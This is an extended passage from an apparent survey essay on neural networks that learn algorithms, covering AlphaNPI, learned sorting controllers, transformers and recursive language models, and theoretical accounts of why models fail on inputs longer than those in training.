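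AlphaNPI did better on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. The recursive solution moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the others on top of it. After training with two disks, AlphaNPI solved every test with up to 12 disks, even without search. The 12-disk puzzle takes at least 4,095 moves. Pierrot and colleagues also argue by induction that an agent that behaves correctly in the basic cases will solve the puzzle for any number of disks.

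AlphaNPI needs no one to show it the steps, but the designer has to provide more than the sub-programs and their tests:

- the level of each sub-program in the hierarchy, and the conditions under which it may start
- an exact model of the environment, so that the search can try actions and take them back
- for recursive sorting, an environment that shrinks to the remaining part of the list at each call

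The poor results without a hierarchy suggest that choosing the sub-programs already solves much of the problem. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control* (2020) later extended the method to continuous control. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues also used rewards to guide program synthesis in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), where they searched for readable programs for an agent in a grid world.

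### Procedures that need fewer steps than the teacher's

A network trained only to imitate can at best match its teacher, but one that is also rewarded for speed may find a better procedure. In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) trained controllers to sort with as few instructions as possible, without giving them tests for individual sub-programs.

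They first had to find a design that worked on lists of all lengths. When the controller received comparisons between all pairs of numbers in the list, it learned to sort lists of 10 to 20 numbers perfectly but failed on every list of 40. They then gave it only four movable pointers and comparisons between the numbers at and next to them. The controller had no hidden state, so it had to store anything it needed to remember in the pointers' positions. After being trained to imitate a teacher, this version sorted every test list of up to 1,000 numbers.

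To make the controller faster, Li and colleagues penalized it slightly for every instruction. They also added a weak imitation term, which compared the controller's choices with those a known algorithm would have made in the same situation. One group of controllers had instructions suited to insertion sort, which moves each number back into its place among those already sorted. Another group could also call functions, which quicksort requires. The table gives the average number of instructions.

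| Numbers to sort | Insertion sort | Learned from insertion sort | Quicksort | Learned from quicksort | Function calls, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,276 | 1,229 | 789 | 728 | 1,316 |
| 200 | 20,134 | 19,939 | 4,217 | 3,914 | 20,321 |
| 1,000 | 501,052 | 500,057 | 27,634 | 25,635 | 502,036 |

All of these controllers sorted every test list correctly. The one that learned from quicksort trained on lists of 30 to 50 numbers and still used 8% fewer instructions than its teacher on lists of 10,000. The improvement over insertion sort was tiny on long lists. With reward alone, the controller found a correct but slow method whose instruction count grows with the square of the list's length. The teacher thus helped mainly by leading the controller to the fast kind of algorithm, which the reward then improved.

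Using fewer instructions doesn't necessarily make the controllers faster, because each instruction requires running a neural network, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can take longer than the simple operations in ordinary quicksort. They also compared the controllers with their own hand-written versions of the algorithms, not with the heavily optimized ones in standard software.

The savings don't always last on longer inputs either. To find an item in a sorted list of 20, a controller that learned from binary search needed 4.1 instructions on average, compared with 6.3 for binary search itself. With 1,000 items, it needed 85.8, compared with 21.8 for binary search. It always gave the right answer, but its shortcuts saved instructions only near the lengths it had trained on.

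In the third task, the controller had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable selection of items under a weight limit. Finding the best selection can take exponential time, so Li and colleagues measured the value of the best one the controller found within a fixed number of steps. After training with 4 to 8 items, the controller did about as well with up to 640 items as a systematic search that had five times as many steps. On this task, the controller trained on reward alone found better selections than the one that also imitated the systematic search.

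## Transformers and language models that write out steps and call sub-programs

The controllers of Li and colleagues, like those of the Neural Turing Machine and the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, were small networks that learned a few procedures from scratch. From 2017 on, the transformer replaced recurrent networks in most work on language. A language model is a large transformer trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its attention mechanism works as a memory, and it can call a program by writing text that other software recognises and carries out. It does both without a write head or a library of program embeddings.

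### Attention as a memory that only grows

In each layer, a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. A language model then compares the query of token i with the keys of all tokens up to and including i, and reads a weighted average of their values:

- a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d)
- r(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j)·v(j)

where d is the length of the vectors. This is a soft, content-based read, and the calculation is almost the same as in the Neural Turing Machine. One difference is that the transformer searches by one vector and retrieves another. Csordás and Schmidhuber had to add a mask to the DNC because its lookups compared the stored data as well as the tag, and separate keys and values avoid that problem.

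Unlike a Neural Turing Machine, a transformer never changes or erases what it has written to memory. Each new token adds one key and one value to each layer's memory, so a write can't damage a neighbouring entry and the model never has to look for a free location. But outdated entries stay. A Neural Turing Machine that keeps a count can replace 3 with 4, whereas a transformer that has written 3 and then 4 holds both and must find the more recent one. The memory also grows at every step, and the model can attend only to a context window of limited length.

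### Each step as an edited copy

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, worked around the lack of overwriting. They trained a transformer to write out the whole tape again after each step, with a few changes, so the current state is always in the latest line. For 4324 + 139, the model writes:

| Line | What happened |
|---|---|
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so carry 1 and write 3 |
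| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 4463 | the answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column that the model is adding. The brackets hold the carry and the answer so far, and finished columns disappear from the next line.

The method depends on reliable copying, so Hou and colleagues used a design that Jelassi and colleagues had developed for that purpose. Of the 16 attention heads in each layer, six attend only to the last few tokens, and the other ten attend to the full context but receive no positional information. The short-range heads can identify the symbols just written, and the others can find the same symbols in the previous line and retrieve what comes next. The Neural Turing Machine solved associative recall in much the same way, by finding a match and moving forward from it.

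The model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits. At 100 digits, it got 98% of sums exactly right, and 97% of products with a one-digit or three-digit number. Hou and colleagues also trained a model to carry out gradient descent on a small regression problem. It generalized from 50 data points to 80 with 95% accuracy, counting small rounding differences as correct. The model also predicted the next tape almost perfectly for ten randomly generated Turing machines, on tapes two to three times the training length. That experiment tested only single steps, so it doesn't show whether errors would build up over a complete run.

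Accuracy on long sums varied with the random seed, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes drops at lengths just beyond the training range. They also prove that a transformer can run a large class of Turing machines this way, but only if, for some fixed n, no sequence of n symbols appears twice on the tape. A number like 1111111111 breaks that condition, and tests with random digits rarely include such numbers. Writing out the steps to add two 100-digit numbers takes about 16,000 symbols, and doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples that.

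Papazov and colleagues estimate that written steps, special position codes and tailored formats together let transformers generalize to two to seven times the training length. Their own controller generalized much further, perhaps partly because it changes one cell of a grid at a time and never has to copy the rest.

### Puzzles and graphs

Showing a transformer every step doesn't always teach it a procedure, even for small problems. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small transformers on complete shortest solutions to four puzzles. Each transformer receives the current state and the goal and predicts the next state. In the tests, it continues from its own predictions. The table gives the best result for each puzzle.

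| Puzzle | Puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Solved, held-out puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Solved, sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block World (rearrange stacks of blocks) | 549 | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 42 | 11.1% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping (swap two rows of pieces) | 2,700 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| River Crossing (ferry pairs of people safely) | 630 | 0% | 0% |

Mannem and colleagues attribute the success on Block World to the puzzle's structure. The network can check a move by looking only at the top of a stack, and the number of moves grows in proportion to the number of blocks. In River Crossing, every move depends on who is on each bank. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^N − 1 moves for N disks, so even rare errors soon ruin a solution.

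On Hanoi, the network solved only a one-disk puzzle. It failed with two disks, which take just three moves, so compounding errors can't explain the result. It probably had too few examples, with only 42 puzzles. Checkers Jumping had the most puzzles, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why the networks solved only those whose starting position was already the goal.

The design of the network mattered too. The more successful transformer, with 60 million weights, processes the state and the goal together. The other has 124 million weights but processes the state before the goal. It solved at most 25% of the held-out Block World puzzles in the training range and none of the larger ones.

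Graph networks learn from similar data. They store an algorithm's state on the nodes and edges of a graph, and each node repeatedly updates its numbers from those of its neighbours, much as the cells of a Neural GPU do. Mannem and colleagues credit Petar Veličković and colleagues with showing in 2020 that such networks can learn graph algorithms by imitating the intermediate states. In 2022 Veličković and others published the CLRS benchmark, which extends this to 30 classical algorithms and is named after the initials of a textbook's authors. The graph specifies which items can affect one another, which a plain transformer has to learn.

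### A language model as a universal computer

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing language model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, can run any program without a change to its weights. They had it imitate a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963. The version they used keeps a string of symbols and repeats three operations:

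1. Look up the rule for the first two symbols.
2. Add that rule's output to the end of the string.
3. Delete the first symbol.

The string acts as a queue, so the system can reach any symbol by cycling through the others. Schuurmans and colleagues translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols into 2,027 such rules. Each prompt contained only the full set of rules, followed by the two symbols to look up. With randomness switched off, the model applied every rule correctly. Since no call contains anything else, these 2,027 checks cover every possible computation, just as the verification sets of Cai and colleagues covered every possible call.

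Unlike Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, this one needs neither hand-chosen weights nor unlimited precision, because the string is stored outside the network. But the model only looks up rules it is given, so the result gives little evidence about which procedures a model can learn. Software also has to move the two-symbol window along the string and put each output at the far end, whereas a language model normally continues from the text it has just read.

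The simulation is slow. When the string has n symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls. For 100 symbols, a single move to the right takes 980,400 calls.

### A million moves without an error

Small, separate calls can also make a language model more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used them to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that wrote out the whole solution in one go had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

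Each call makes one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model answers with the next move and the resulting position. The system asks repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), then the probability of getting all s moves right is

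P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and the system takes a single answer per move, the chance of finishing without an error is about 1 in 10^456. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the model repeatedly gets some positions wrong. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discard any answer that is too long or has the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time, far more often than short ones. With a required lead of three votes, the small model gpt-4.1-mini made every move correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

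Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so their result concerns only execution. Voting makes it less likely that a wrong position gets through, but if one does, the next isolated call has no history that could reveal the mistake. *LEAD* (2026) uses one-move calls as a baseline for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and distinguishes errors in choosing a move from errors in working out the resulting position.

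### Models that call themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which the model itself decides how to divide the work. The system stores the user's input, which can be millions of tokens long, as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only a description of it, such as its length and a short extract. The model then writes code that can search the input, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. The code stores the answers in further variables, and the model sees only a shortened version of anything the code prints. Because the calls can be inside a loop, a few lines of code can start thousands of them.

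Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the model it calls. With one level of calls, the code calls an ordinary language model. With three levels, the called models can also write code and make their own calls.

| Task | Input length, tokens | GPT-5 alone | Variable, no calls | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about program code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
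| Research across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Questions about nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

External memory and callable programs help with different tasks. When the answer depends on a few documents among many, keeping the input in a variable provides nearly all the benefit. Calling programs matters more when the model has to interpret almost every entry, which simple code can't do. The exact scores on that last task are uncertain because it has only 20 questions.

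More recursion can lower accuracy. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, accuracy on the third task fell from 48% with one level to 26% with two, because the model often made syntax errors and the extra level spread them to the sub-calls. Calls can also be expensive. On the same task, one level of calls raised GPT-5's average cost per question from $0.14 to $0.43.

Dividing a problem well is still difficult. On a set of long reasoning problems, the later GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% without calls, 50.6% with calls, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints on how to divide them. In mathematics, calls without hints reduced its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding hints raised it to 32.0%.

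*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) reduced the idea to two commands. *Call* pauses the current text and starts a new one that contains only the sub-problem. *Return* deletes the new text and adds only its answer to the paused one. The paused texts form a stack, as in the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, but here a program and its arguments are ordinary text.

Yang and colleagues prove that if each text can hold on the order of S tokens, where S is at least the input length, such a model can solve any problem that takes a Turing machine up to 2^O(S) steps. A model that writes everything in one text would need room for exponentially many tokens. One that keeps summarizing its text to save space can solve only problems that need about S cells of memory. But the recursion may have to be exponentially deep, and the model may solve the same sub-problem many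 times. Recursion also doesn't help a call that has to read a long input all at once.

Yang and colleagues returned to training on traces. They fine-tuned one model on recursive searches for solutions to logic problems and trained another from scratch on an exact solver's analysis of Go on a four-by-four board. On Go, the recursive model did better than models that kept all their work in one text, including on searches longer than those in training. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design and studies how learning changes when a model reads only the active text.

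A network can call the right sub-program and still misread the result. In *Beyond the Parameter Monolith*, Bochkov (2026) connected a network to a program that did exact arithmetic. The network always chose the right operation, and the program always computed the right number. But when the result came back as a single vector, the network reported it correctly in fewer than 9% of tests. It did better when it received the digits in separate positions.

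### Influence and resemblance

The older systems are precedents for these models because they worked in similar ways, but their influence is harder to show. The clearest case of influence is the work of Papazov and colleagues, who say they hope to revive the tape controllers of Zaremba and Sutskever. Hou and colleagues cite the Neural Turing Machine and the Neural GPU as designs inspired by Turing machines, but their method builds directly on later work on written steps and copying. Mannem and colleagues list the Neural Turing Machine and the Neural Programmer-Interpreter as early attempts to teach networks algorithms.

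Some researchers worked on both generations. Łukasz Kaiser, who designed the Neural GPU with Ilya Sutskever, was one of the eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Kaiser, Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba are also credited, with many others, on OpenAI's 2024 report on o1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They knew the earlier work, but that doesn't show which ideas they took from it.

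Similar mechanisms are even weaker evidence of descent. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced soft attention for machine translation in 2014, the same year as the Neural Turing Machine, so the transformer's read operation need not have come from the Neural Turing Machine. Zhang and colleagues cite neither the Neural Turing Machine nor the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, and present recursive language models as a response to the limits of coding agents and of methods that summarize long inputs. Calls and stacks are standard programming tools, so both groups could have taken them from there. On this evidence, recursive language models resemble the Neural Programmer-Interpreter but don't descend from it.

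The Neural Programmer-Interpreter and GPT-5 differ most in what the designer has to supply. Reed and de Freitas had to train the Neural Programmer-Interpreter on new traces even for MAX, a program that makes two calls. GPT-5 received general instructions and a few examples, and wrote a new program for each input. Examples from unrelated tasks also improved its results. It had no traces for these particular combinations of calls, although its training text and code presumably included many ways to divide a problem.

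Smaller models did this less well. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights, struggled until Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 recorded runs of a larger model. Its scores then rose by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to those in the recordings.

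## Why success on short inputs often fails on longer ones

Nearly all of these systems worked at the lengths they trained on, but they differed in how far past those lengths they stayed correct. The table gives one task for each system.

| System and task | Training data | Longest training input | Longest input solved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine, copy | inputs and outputs | 20 vectors | 50 vectors, with very few mistakes | at 120, one vector came out twice and displaced the rest |
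| Sparse Access Memory, associative recall | inputs and outputs | 10,000 steps | 200,000 steps | nothing reported |
| Differentiable Neural Computer, shortest paths | inputs and outputs | 75 edges | much larger graphs, after a correction | accuracy near zero once the memory grew |
| Soft stacks, binary addition | inputs and outputs | under 20 digits in total | 60 digits | other runs failed to generalize |
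| Neural GPU, binary addition | inputs and outputs | 20 bits | 2,000 random bits | carries across more than about 20 columns |
| Neural Random-Access Machine, copy | inputs and outputs | 15 items | any length, by inspection | nothing on this task |
| Tape controller with Q-learning, adding two numbers | rewards | length 100 | length 1,000 | mistakes on harder tasks at thousands of digits |
| AlphaNPI, recursive sorting | rewards and a test for each sub-program | 4 numbers | 100 numbers, with search | frequent errors without search |
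| Looping Neural Programmer-Interpreter, sorting | full traces | 20 numbers | about 60 numbers | pointers moved the wrong number of steps |
| Recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter, addition | full traces with recursive calls | 3 digits | any length, by proof | nothing |
| Grid controller, decimal addition | traces of actions | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | four of nine runs failed the tests |
| Transformer that rewrites its tape, addition | written steps | 50 digits | 100 digits, 98% right | some seeds failed just past the training range |

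More detailed supervision did not always help a system handle longer inputs. The looping Neural Programmer-Interpreter was trained on every step of every sub-program, yet it sorted lists only about three times as long as those in training. The Neural GPU, trained only on finished sums, could add random numbers a hundred times as long as those in its training. The task also matters. The looping design failed on lists of 60 numbers but could add numbers with 3,000 digits. Because each team chose its own tasks, training lengths and standard of success, we can't tell from the table which part of a design made the difference.

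### Fifteen tasks under the same conditions

Delétang and colleagues compared several designs under the same conditions. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. Each task has a level in the Chomsky hierarchy, set by the simplest kind of machine that can carry it out. A series of blanks follows the input, and the network must give one symbol of the answer at each. The score is the average share of correct symbols in the best of ten random seeds, and 90% counts as a pass. The table shows how many tasks each design passed.

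| Network | Regular (4 tasks) | Context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with a soft stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| The same with a soft tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Since the stack and tape networks have the same kind of controller as the simple network, their memory accounts for the extra tasks they pass. With a stack, the network could reverse a string, carry out a list of pushes and pops, and evaluate arithmetic with nested brackets. In the bracket task, it pushed the running result at every opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. With a tape, it could also duplicate a string, find a symbol missing from one of two copies, write out every second symbol before the others, and add binary numbers. As He and Wu point out, though, the tape network's best scores relied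 on a move its designers had built in, which let the head jump by exactly the length of the input.

Many of the networks that failed on longer inputs had learned the task perfectly at the training lengths, and more training data did not help them. No design could multiply or take square roots. Schoolbook multiplication needs more work than one step per symbol allows.

The transformer passed only two tasks: deciding whether the first and last symbols of a string differ, and sorting, where the order of the input doesn't matter. Delétang and colleagues suspected that it failed the others because of the signals that mark each symbol's position, which take new values once the input is longer than any in training. In the string-reversal task, activity in the network's first layer looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150.

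Later work partly confirmed this. In 2023, Ruoss and colleagues numbered the training symbols with random positions between 1 and 2,048, so that no position in the tests was new. By He and Wu's account, the best transformer score in that study was 95% on reversal, up from 62%, but only 75% on duplication and 65% on binary addition. New positions were an obstacle, but not the only one. The Chomsky hierarchy was also too coarse for transformers. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained them on strings of up to 200 symbols from 50 regular languages and tested them on strings of up to 500. All 50 languages belong to the lowest level of the hierarchy, so the study sorts them by whether a restricted formal language called C-RASP can express them.

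Two of the original failures now look less fundamental. One is finding a missing symbol, where the best LSTM of Delétang and colleagues did little better than chance but all three of He and Wu's LSTMs succeeded. With only two kinds of symbol, the missing one is whichever makes the total number of 1s even. An LSTM can keep track of that, so the earlier networks failed because of how they were trained. The other is solving an equation such as (x + 1) = 1, a task that no design passed. Delétang and colleagues thought that a machine would have to try every value of x at once, since the result comes last. He and Wu showed that the task is feasible by hand-writing a controller that keeps the running value in the form ax + b and solves for x at the end, but no network has learned to do the task.

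### Growing quantities and simple matches

He and Wu trace failures on long inputs to the information a network uses to decide what to do. They call a quantity a coordinate if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as a position, a count or an elapsed time does. A coincidence records only whether two things are the same, so it takes the same few values at every length.

One way for a network to reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position and then look up the positions in reverse order. If the network was trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has never used position 41, so the training data doesn't determine what it will do there.

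The other method moves a counter but never reads its value. For each incoming symbol, it moves the counter up by one and stores the symbol with the new count. To answer, it retrieves the symbol most recently stored at the current count, outputs it, and moves the counter down by one. For the string 110, it stores 1, 1 and 0 at counts 1, 2 and 3. It then retrieves 0, 1 and 1 at counts 3, 2 and 1, which gives 011.

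In string reversal, the next action depends only on whether the network is still reading, which symbol it sees, and which symbol it has retrieved. Each combination of these is what He and Wu call a situation. Reversal has eight situations, and all of them occur in strings of one or two symbols, so even a string of 500 symbols produces no new ones.

Their theorem has a negative half, which concerns coordinates, and a positive half. For the negative half, suppose network A reads positions and correctly reverses every string of up to N symbols. On some longer string, it will reach a position p that it never reached on those strings. Let network B be identical to A, except that it outputs a different symbol at p. The two networks agree on every string of up to N symbols, so they fit any training set of such strings equally well, but B gets the longer string wrong. The binary adder that stops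 at a fourth digit is an example of a network like B.

This proves that B exists. It doesn't prove that training will find B, so a network that reads positions may still generalize.

The positive half concerns networks that respond only to the combination of the current symbol and one of a limited set of internal states. If there are S possible combinations and A possible actions, there are at most A^S rules. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it fails. Let N_teach be the length of the longest of these inputs. A network that is correct on all inputs up to length N_teach can't be following a wrong rule, so it is correct on every input that its memory can hold.

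N_teach may be very large, and the proof gives no practical way to find it. It also grows with the network's spare capacity. If the right procedure needs k internal states and the controller has K, then

N_teach ≥ ⌊K/k⌋ − 1

because the controller can use the extra states to count symbols and change its answers after a certain number. With k = 2 and K = 100, it can answer correctly up to 48 symbols and go wrong at 49.

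Much shorter inputs are enough if the network also makes the same moves and stores the same things as the right procedure, because training then only has to cover each situation once. He and Wu ran their hand-written procedures on random inputs to find the length at which new situations stop appearing. That length was 2 for reversal, 9 for binary addition, 15 for arithmetic modulo 5 and 49 for equations. Delétang and colleagues trained on lengths only up to 40, which may be one reason why no network learned to solve equations.

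### Reversing a million symbols

He and Wu built a machine with three such counters. Each has five rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions, which advance together, so the counter repeats only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps. The controller, a GRU with 256 units, can move a counter by up to two steps in either direction or reset it to zero. It receives the current symbol and whatever the machine retrieves, but never the counters' values. The researchers designed the memory, and only the controller learned from inputs and correct outputs.

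They trained it three times on each of the same fifteen tasks, with up to six attempts each time. Of the 45 runs, 30 learned the training lengths, and 27 of those 30 were at least 99% accurate on lengths 41 to 500. Nineteen LSTM runs and 19 transformer runs also learned the training lengths, but 12 of the LSTM runs and none of the transformer runs were that accurate on the longer inputs.

The machine solved nine tasks, based on its average over three runs. Every LSTM and transformer failed five of these, including duplication and binary addition. The tape network of Delétang and colleagues had already passed all five, and eleven tasks in total, though by a more lenient standard. The machine therefore doesn't extend the range of tasks that networks can learn, and its main contribution is evidence for the theory.

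It also failed at arithmetic with nested brackets, although He and Wu had hand-written a controller that does this with a single counter. Training doesn't always make use of a suitable memory. In two of the three runs, the network mostly kept the input in its hidden state instead. When the researchers cut off its memory, it still got 83% and 84% of the answers right at the training lengths, compared with 90% with the memory. On longer inputs it scored below 30%, and guessing would score 20%.

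He and Wu trained the machine to reverse strings of at most five symbols. Without retraining the controller, they then replaced the machine's rings with larger ones of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which give just over a million combinations. In all three runs, the machine reversed a random string of a million symbols without an error. The replacement works because the controller never receives the counters' values, so it can't depend on how many values there are.

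If the string has more symbols than the counter has values, the later answers retrieve the wrong records. With random bits, these are still right half the time. For a counter with L values and a string of n symbols, the expected accuracy is

(L + ½(n − L))/n

which is 75% for L = 60 and n = 120. The measured accuracy differed from this formula by only 0.27 percentage points on average.

He and Wu also varied the training length on six tasks. All 72 runs learned their training inputs, but the 21 whose inputs were too short to contain every situation all failed to generalize. Binary addition shows that meeting every situation may still not be enough. After training on sums of up to 10 symbols, which a wrong rule could also fit, the machine got all of its training lengths right but added no pair of 100-bit numbers correctly. Training on up to 20 symbols nearly eliminated the wrong rule, and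 the machine then got at least 99.2% of the 100-bit sums right.

### Which earlier failures this explains

The account fits the looping Neural Programmer-Interpreter's trouble with counting sweeps very well. A count of comparisons is a coordinate, and on arrays of two numbers, "stop after one comparison" and "stop at the end" produce the same behavior. Recursion removes the count, leaving a finite set of cases that Cai and colleagues could check, much as He and Wu list situations. The LSTM tape controllers had the same problem when reversing a string, because they relied partly on timing to decide when to turn around.

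The theorem fits repeat copy less well. It explains why training left the Neural Turing Machine's behaviour undetermined for unseen repeat counts, but not why Aleš found far fewer errors when the string length doubled along with the number of repeats.

Blurred addresses are a less obvious case of the same problem. A soft lookup should indicate only whether two positions match, but the strength of a partial match also depends on the distance between them, which is itself a coordinate. This would explain why He and Wu's own machine failed on long inputs when they left its positions soft. The Differentiable Neural Computer had a related problem when its memory grew, because its controller then received blended memory reads unlike those in training.

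The Neural GPU's failure on long carries is harder to classify. Every cell follows the same local rule, so a carry across 50 columns should work if a carry across five does. But the cells' continuous values may drift as the carry travels, and the training data contained hardly any long carries. Wei's version, which used discrete cells and more detailed supervision, avoided the failure, but it isn't clear which change mattered more.

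Other failures had different causes. The Neural Turing Machine could run out of memory locations, and the Differentiable Neural Computer could run out of planning steps. Some Differentiable Neural Computers never learned to use their memory. Long lists involved only familiar kinds of situations for the recursive version of AlphaNPI, but it had not learned to handle all of them well enough to sort reliably without search.

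The random seed also affects whether a network works on longer inputs. The Neural Turing Machines that Faria and Candido Junior trained on each task differed only in their seed, and most made mistakes on longer inputs. The theorem shows that a wrong rule can fit the data, but it doesn't explain why only some seeds lead to one.

### Memory, supervision and the bias of training

Delétang and colleagues treat memory as the main factor, concluding that networks without an extendable memory can't climb the Chomsky hierarchy, however much data they receive. A sorting experiment by He and Wu also shows that memory sets a limit. They trained their machine to sort strings made of three, four or five kinds of symbol. Their method needs k − 1 separate counts to sort k kinds. None of the 15 runs with fewer counters learned even the training lengths. With k − 1 counters, one run in three sorted perfectly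 at every length tested.

A small change to a task can also increase the memory it requires. The LSTM of Delétang and colleagues judged whether a string had an odd number of 1s, and it was 100% accurate up to length 500. That task requires remembering only one bit. Faria and Candido Junior had their network read the whole string before listing the answer for every prefix. Those answers reveal every symbol, so the network had to remember the entire string. Their best LSTM got only 9% of the longer strings entirely right.

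But a lack of memory can't be the whole explanation. The looping and recursive versions of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter worked on the same scratch pad, and blurring the positions in He and Wu's machine removed no storage. In both comparisons, the networks had enough memory and differed in how they used it.

Papazov and colleagues emphasize supervision. Their method for generalizing to very long inputs combines a controller that can keep track of its state, an unlimited external grid, and traces of an expert's actions. They cite Gold's theorem to support their argument for supervision, but the theorem doesn't rule out learning tasks as simple as addition from inputs and outputs. Their strongest practical evidence is generalization from three digits to 5,000. They contrast their method with the tape controllers of Zaremba and Sutskever, which had a similar kind of memory but learned only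 from rewards for correct output.

Still, detailed traces are neither necessary nor sufficient. A machine by He and Wu reversed a million symbols after training only on inputs and outputs, while the looping Neural Programmer-Interpreter had full traces and still learned to stop at the wrong time. Traces do make the problem easier, for a reason that follows from the theorem. A network trained only on answers can use any procedure that produces them, so the training inputs must be long enough to expose every wrong procedure. Full traces combined with a hidden state that resets at every call allow far fewer procedures. Traces of actions alone do not constrain the hidden state, which is why the adder that stops at the fourth digit can match every such trace for numbers of up to three digits.

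That leaves the bias of the training process, its tendency to find some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. Delétang and colleagues note that this bias depends on the architecture, the training method and the starting weights. I expect it to matter most where the data don't determine the rule, and the experiments support this.

He and Wu gave the controller an extra input that counted the steps so far. The trained machines did not use this input on reversal, duplication and the stack task, and their accuracy stayed almost perfect at length 500. They relied on it for arithmetic modulo 5, where accuracy at that length fell to between 29% and 67%.

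Nobody can yet predict which of these will happen, and common ways of reporting results don't show how often each one does. Delétang and colleagues report the best score from ten random seeds, and *DeltaProduct* (2025), which applies the parity and modular arithmetic tests to a newer kind of recurrent network, reports the best from three. A best score shows that a design can learn a task, but someone training a single network also needs to know how likely it is to succeed.

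Researchers can sometimes detect the problem without any long inputs. He and Wu took inputs of 31 to 40 symbols and shifted the step count by up to 460, as if the network were far into a much longer input. This changed at most 0.05% of the answers on reversal, duplication and the stack task, but 33% to 55% on arithmetic modulo 5, so the test correctly identified the networks that would fail. It was easy to run because the researchers had supplied the count. If an LSTM has built its own count and spread it across its hidden state, researchers have to find that count before they can shift it.
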